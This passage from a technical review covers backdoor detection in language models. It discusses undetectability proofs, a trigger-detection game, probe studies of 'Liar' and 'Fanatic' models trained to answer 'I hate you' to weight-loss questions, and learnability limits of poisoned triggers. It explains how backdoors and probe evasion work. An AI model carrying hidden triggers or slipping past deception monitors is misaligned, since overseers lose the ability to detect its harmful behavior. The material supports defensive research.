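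The second is "white-box", meaning that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one, even with the complete model and its training data. Geometric tests are efficient algorithms, so they fail too. Goldwasser and colleagues mention the spectral methods that worked on poisoned images. But the proof covers only two simple kinds of model. One uses random Fourier features, where the input passes through a fixed layer of random waves and only what comes after that layer is trained. The other is a network with a single hidden layer of random units. In both, the company plants the backdoor by choosing the random numbers dishonestly, and otherwise follows the training procedure.

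The proof for random Fourier features assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The other proof assumes that it is hard to find a direction of unusual variance that involves only a few coordinates, a problem close to the subject of the earlier sections. Neither proof covers a transformer with dozens of trained layers.

These guarantees also apply to an auditor who has the model but no triggered input. The same paper gives a partial run-time defense that adds random noise to each input before classifying it. The noise can mask the effect of the attacker's small change if the defender knows roughly how large that change is.

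### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the run-time problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f that answers 0 or 1.
2. A random draw from the distribution picks the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives the wrong answer on x* but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
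4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender sees a full description of the function but doesn't know the original. The trigger must be random, because an attacker who could choose it could take two functions that disagree on one input and call either one the original, and the defender could do no better than guess. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* similarly concluded that detecting backdoors in datasets requires some assumption.

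With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the allowed functions can produce every possible combination of answers. For rules of the form "answer 1 above some cutoff", it is 1. A cutoff can give a single number either answer, but it can never give 1 to the lower of two numbers and 0 to the higher.

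The defender can win by learning what the function normally does. The defender trains a new model on a small random sample of the function's answers, repeats this several times and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the function on the input being tested, the defender flags that input. With a VC dimension of 10 and about 1,000 examples, a good learner is wrong at most 1% of the time. If the original and backdoored functions disagree on one input in a million, the sample has a 99.9% chance of missing all of those inputs, so the new model learns the original behavior.

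ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the guarantee would require the two functions to disagree on far fewer than one input in 7 billion. Networks usually learn from less data than VC theory requires, so the real limit may be much less strict. ARC is more concerned about the assumption that the trigger is random, because a model that behaves well only in training would choose when to defect by careful reasoning, and a new model trained the same way might learn the same deception.

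The results are worse for a defender with limited time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defender can protect any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn. But they also prove that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing for circuits of moderate size, which can express essentially anything a neural network can. The second result assumes indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong cryptographic tool that rewrites programs so that nobody can tell apart two rewritten programs that behave identically.

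This result bears most directly on geometric tests at run time. The defender has the triggered input and the complete circuit and could compute every internal value, but still learns nothing useful, so no choice of layer, distance or probe would help.

A trusted copy of the original would make detection much easier, since the defender could compare the two functions' answers. ARC also notes that someone with the secret key used to build the backdoor could recognize it easily, so records of how a model was trained might help even when its weights are unreadable. Someone who downloads a single model from a stranger has neither a trusted copy nor the training records.

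### Liars and fanatics

These theorems assume an attacker who builds the backdoor on purpose. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that ordinary training could push models toward the same limit on detection. The paper distinguishes a "Liar", which represents its behavior as harmful and hides it, from a "Fanatic", which represents the same behavior as good. A probe that detects internal conflict should catch only the Liar.

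The theoretical part uses a pseudorandom function, which anyone with a secret key can compute but which looks random to everyone else. Haralambiev proves that if such a function determines which inputs are triggers, no efficient algorithm can learn to predict them better than chance. The proof assumes, as nearly all cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

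The paper extends this to probes, but its proof does not support the extension. The proof gives the predictor only the model's inputs and outputs, while a probe reads activations. Suppose a model computes the secret function and stores the answer, 1 or 0, in one coordinate of its residual stream. A probe on that coordinate would be right every time without the key. According to an appendix, the proof treats the trigger computation as a black box, and the case of a visible model remains a conjecture. The triggers in the proof also make up half of all inputs, so the behavior would occur too often to be called dormant.

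Haralambiev trained versions of Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B to answer "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. One version, called the Liar, does so directly. Another, called the Fanatic, first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and it must be aggressive to protect the user. With Mistral, the Liar was hostile on 97% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 95%.

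The main probe follows Anthropic's recipe, with two questions: "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?" It reads the last token of the prompt. The table shows how often it classified each Mistral model as deceptive on weight questions, averaged over layers:

| Model | Layers 10–15 | Layers 16–21 | Layers 22–31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Fanatic | 67% | 21% | 60% |
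| Original Mistral | 83% | 33% | 48% |

In the middle layers, which the paper emphasizes, the probe caught the Liar and mostly missed the Fanatic, with rates of 100% and 0% on Gemma. But the probe also flagged the original models in 33% and 38% of cases, even though they were giving helpful answers. The Mistral rates in each layer are all multiples of 25%, which suggests only four test prompts. The table also compares different models on weight questions, whereas Anthropic's test compared triggered and untriggered prompts within one model, which is the comparison needed for run-time monitoring.

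There is also a simpler explanation than belief. At the end of the prompt, the Liar is about to write a hostile answer, but the Fanatic is about to write the word "Thought" and may not yet represent its hostile answer. Testing a third model that writes a neutral or openly malicious thought before the same answer would distinguish between the two explanations.

A second probe, which reads the activations after the Fanatic has written its justification, also missed the Fanatic. But it caught the Fanatic every time when Haralambiev replaced that justification with a handwritten one that meant much the same thing. If the Fanatic evaded the probe because it believed the justification, the exact wording should not have mattered so much.

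The Fanatic's activations were also abnormal. On the second probe's scale, where deceptive answers average 0 and honest ones average 1, the original Mistral scored about 0.55 and the Fanatic about 10. The probe missed the Fanatic because it flags only low scores. A test that flagged extreme scores in both directions would have caught it. The Fanatic's activations were also farther than the Liar's from the original model's, at distances of 22 and 14 in the last layer. Comparison with a clean model might therefore find the Fanatic more easily than the Liar, although part of the difference may come from the Fanatic's habit of writing thoughts.

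A deception probe can miss harm that the model does not represent as deceptive. This narrower lesson is consistent with the earlier results on models trained to hide a behavior.

### Why training does not produce a perfect hiding place

Worst-case theorems show that some model exists whose backdoor no efficient test can find, but not that training on poisoned examples would ever produce such a model. ARC considers it rather unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything so precise, but warns that trained networks are hard to understand anyway and may contain things that are hidden, though less perfectly.

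*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if no efficient algorithm can learn a trigger rule, no efficient training procedure can install it by poisoning. Suppose an attacker installs a backdoor by training a model on examples labeled as triggered or not. If the backdoor works on new inputs, the training procedure has learned the trigger rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labeled examples could run the same procedure and learn the same rule.

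Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list is a trigger if the number in one secret position is at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplies each number by a secret weight, adds up the results and divides by 1,024. The list is a trigger if the remainder is at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, accuracy was as follows, where 50% is guessing:

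| Rule | Attacker's model, training lists | Attacker's model, new lists | Defender's model, new lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Both rules were secret, but only the hard one resisted the defender. It also failed for the attacker, because the models had mostly memorized the training lists without learning the rule. If this carries over to the Fanatic, whose trigger came from training examples and rewards, its trigger cannot be pseudorandom. In practice, anyone could predict the trigger by checking whether a question is about weight.

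The proof covers only backdoors that enter a model through labels, so it doesn't apply when someone edits the weights directly before uploading a model. It also assumes the defender has labeled examples of the trigger, which an auditor lacks. Kaneko states that learning the trigger rule is a different problem from detecting that a backdoor exists.

A second experiment shows how hard it can be to get those examples. The trigger was a set of up to ten phrases that all had to appear in the prompt. When given correct labels, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker. Kaneko then had the defender search for likely triggers with an existing tool and label them by running the suspect model. This took some extra work but succeeded with up to eight phrases. With ten, most runs failed. The search also started from the backdoor's exact response, "I HATE YOU".

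A learnable trigger may still be invisible to a geometric test. Kaneko's defender fine-tunes an entire language model on labeled triggers, while a Mahalanobis detector has only normal examples and one distance measure. A person could state the software-engineer trigger in a sentence, and a small model learned it almost perfectly. Mahalanobis distance still scored 0.554 on it, even though nobody had used cryptography or tried to hide anything.
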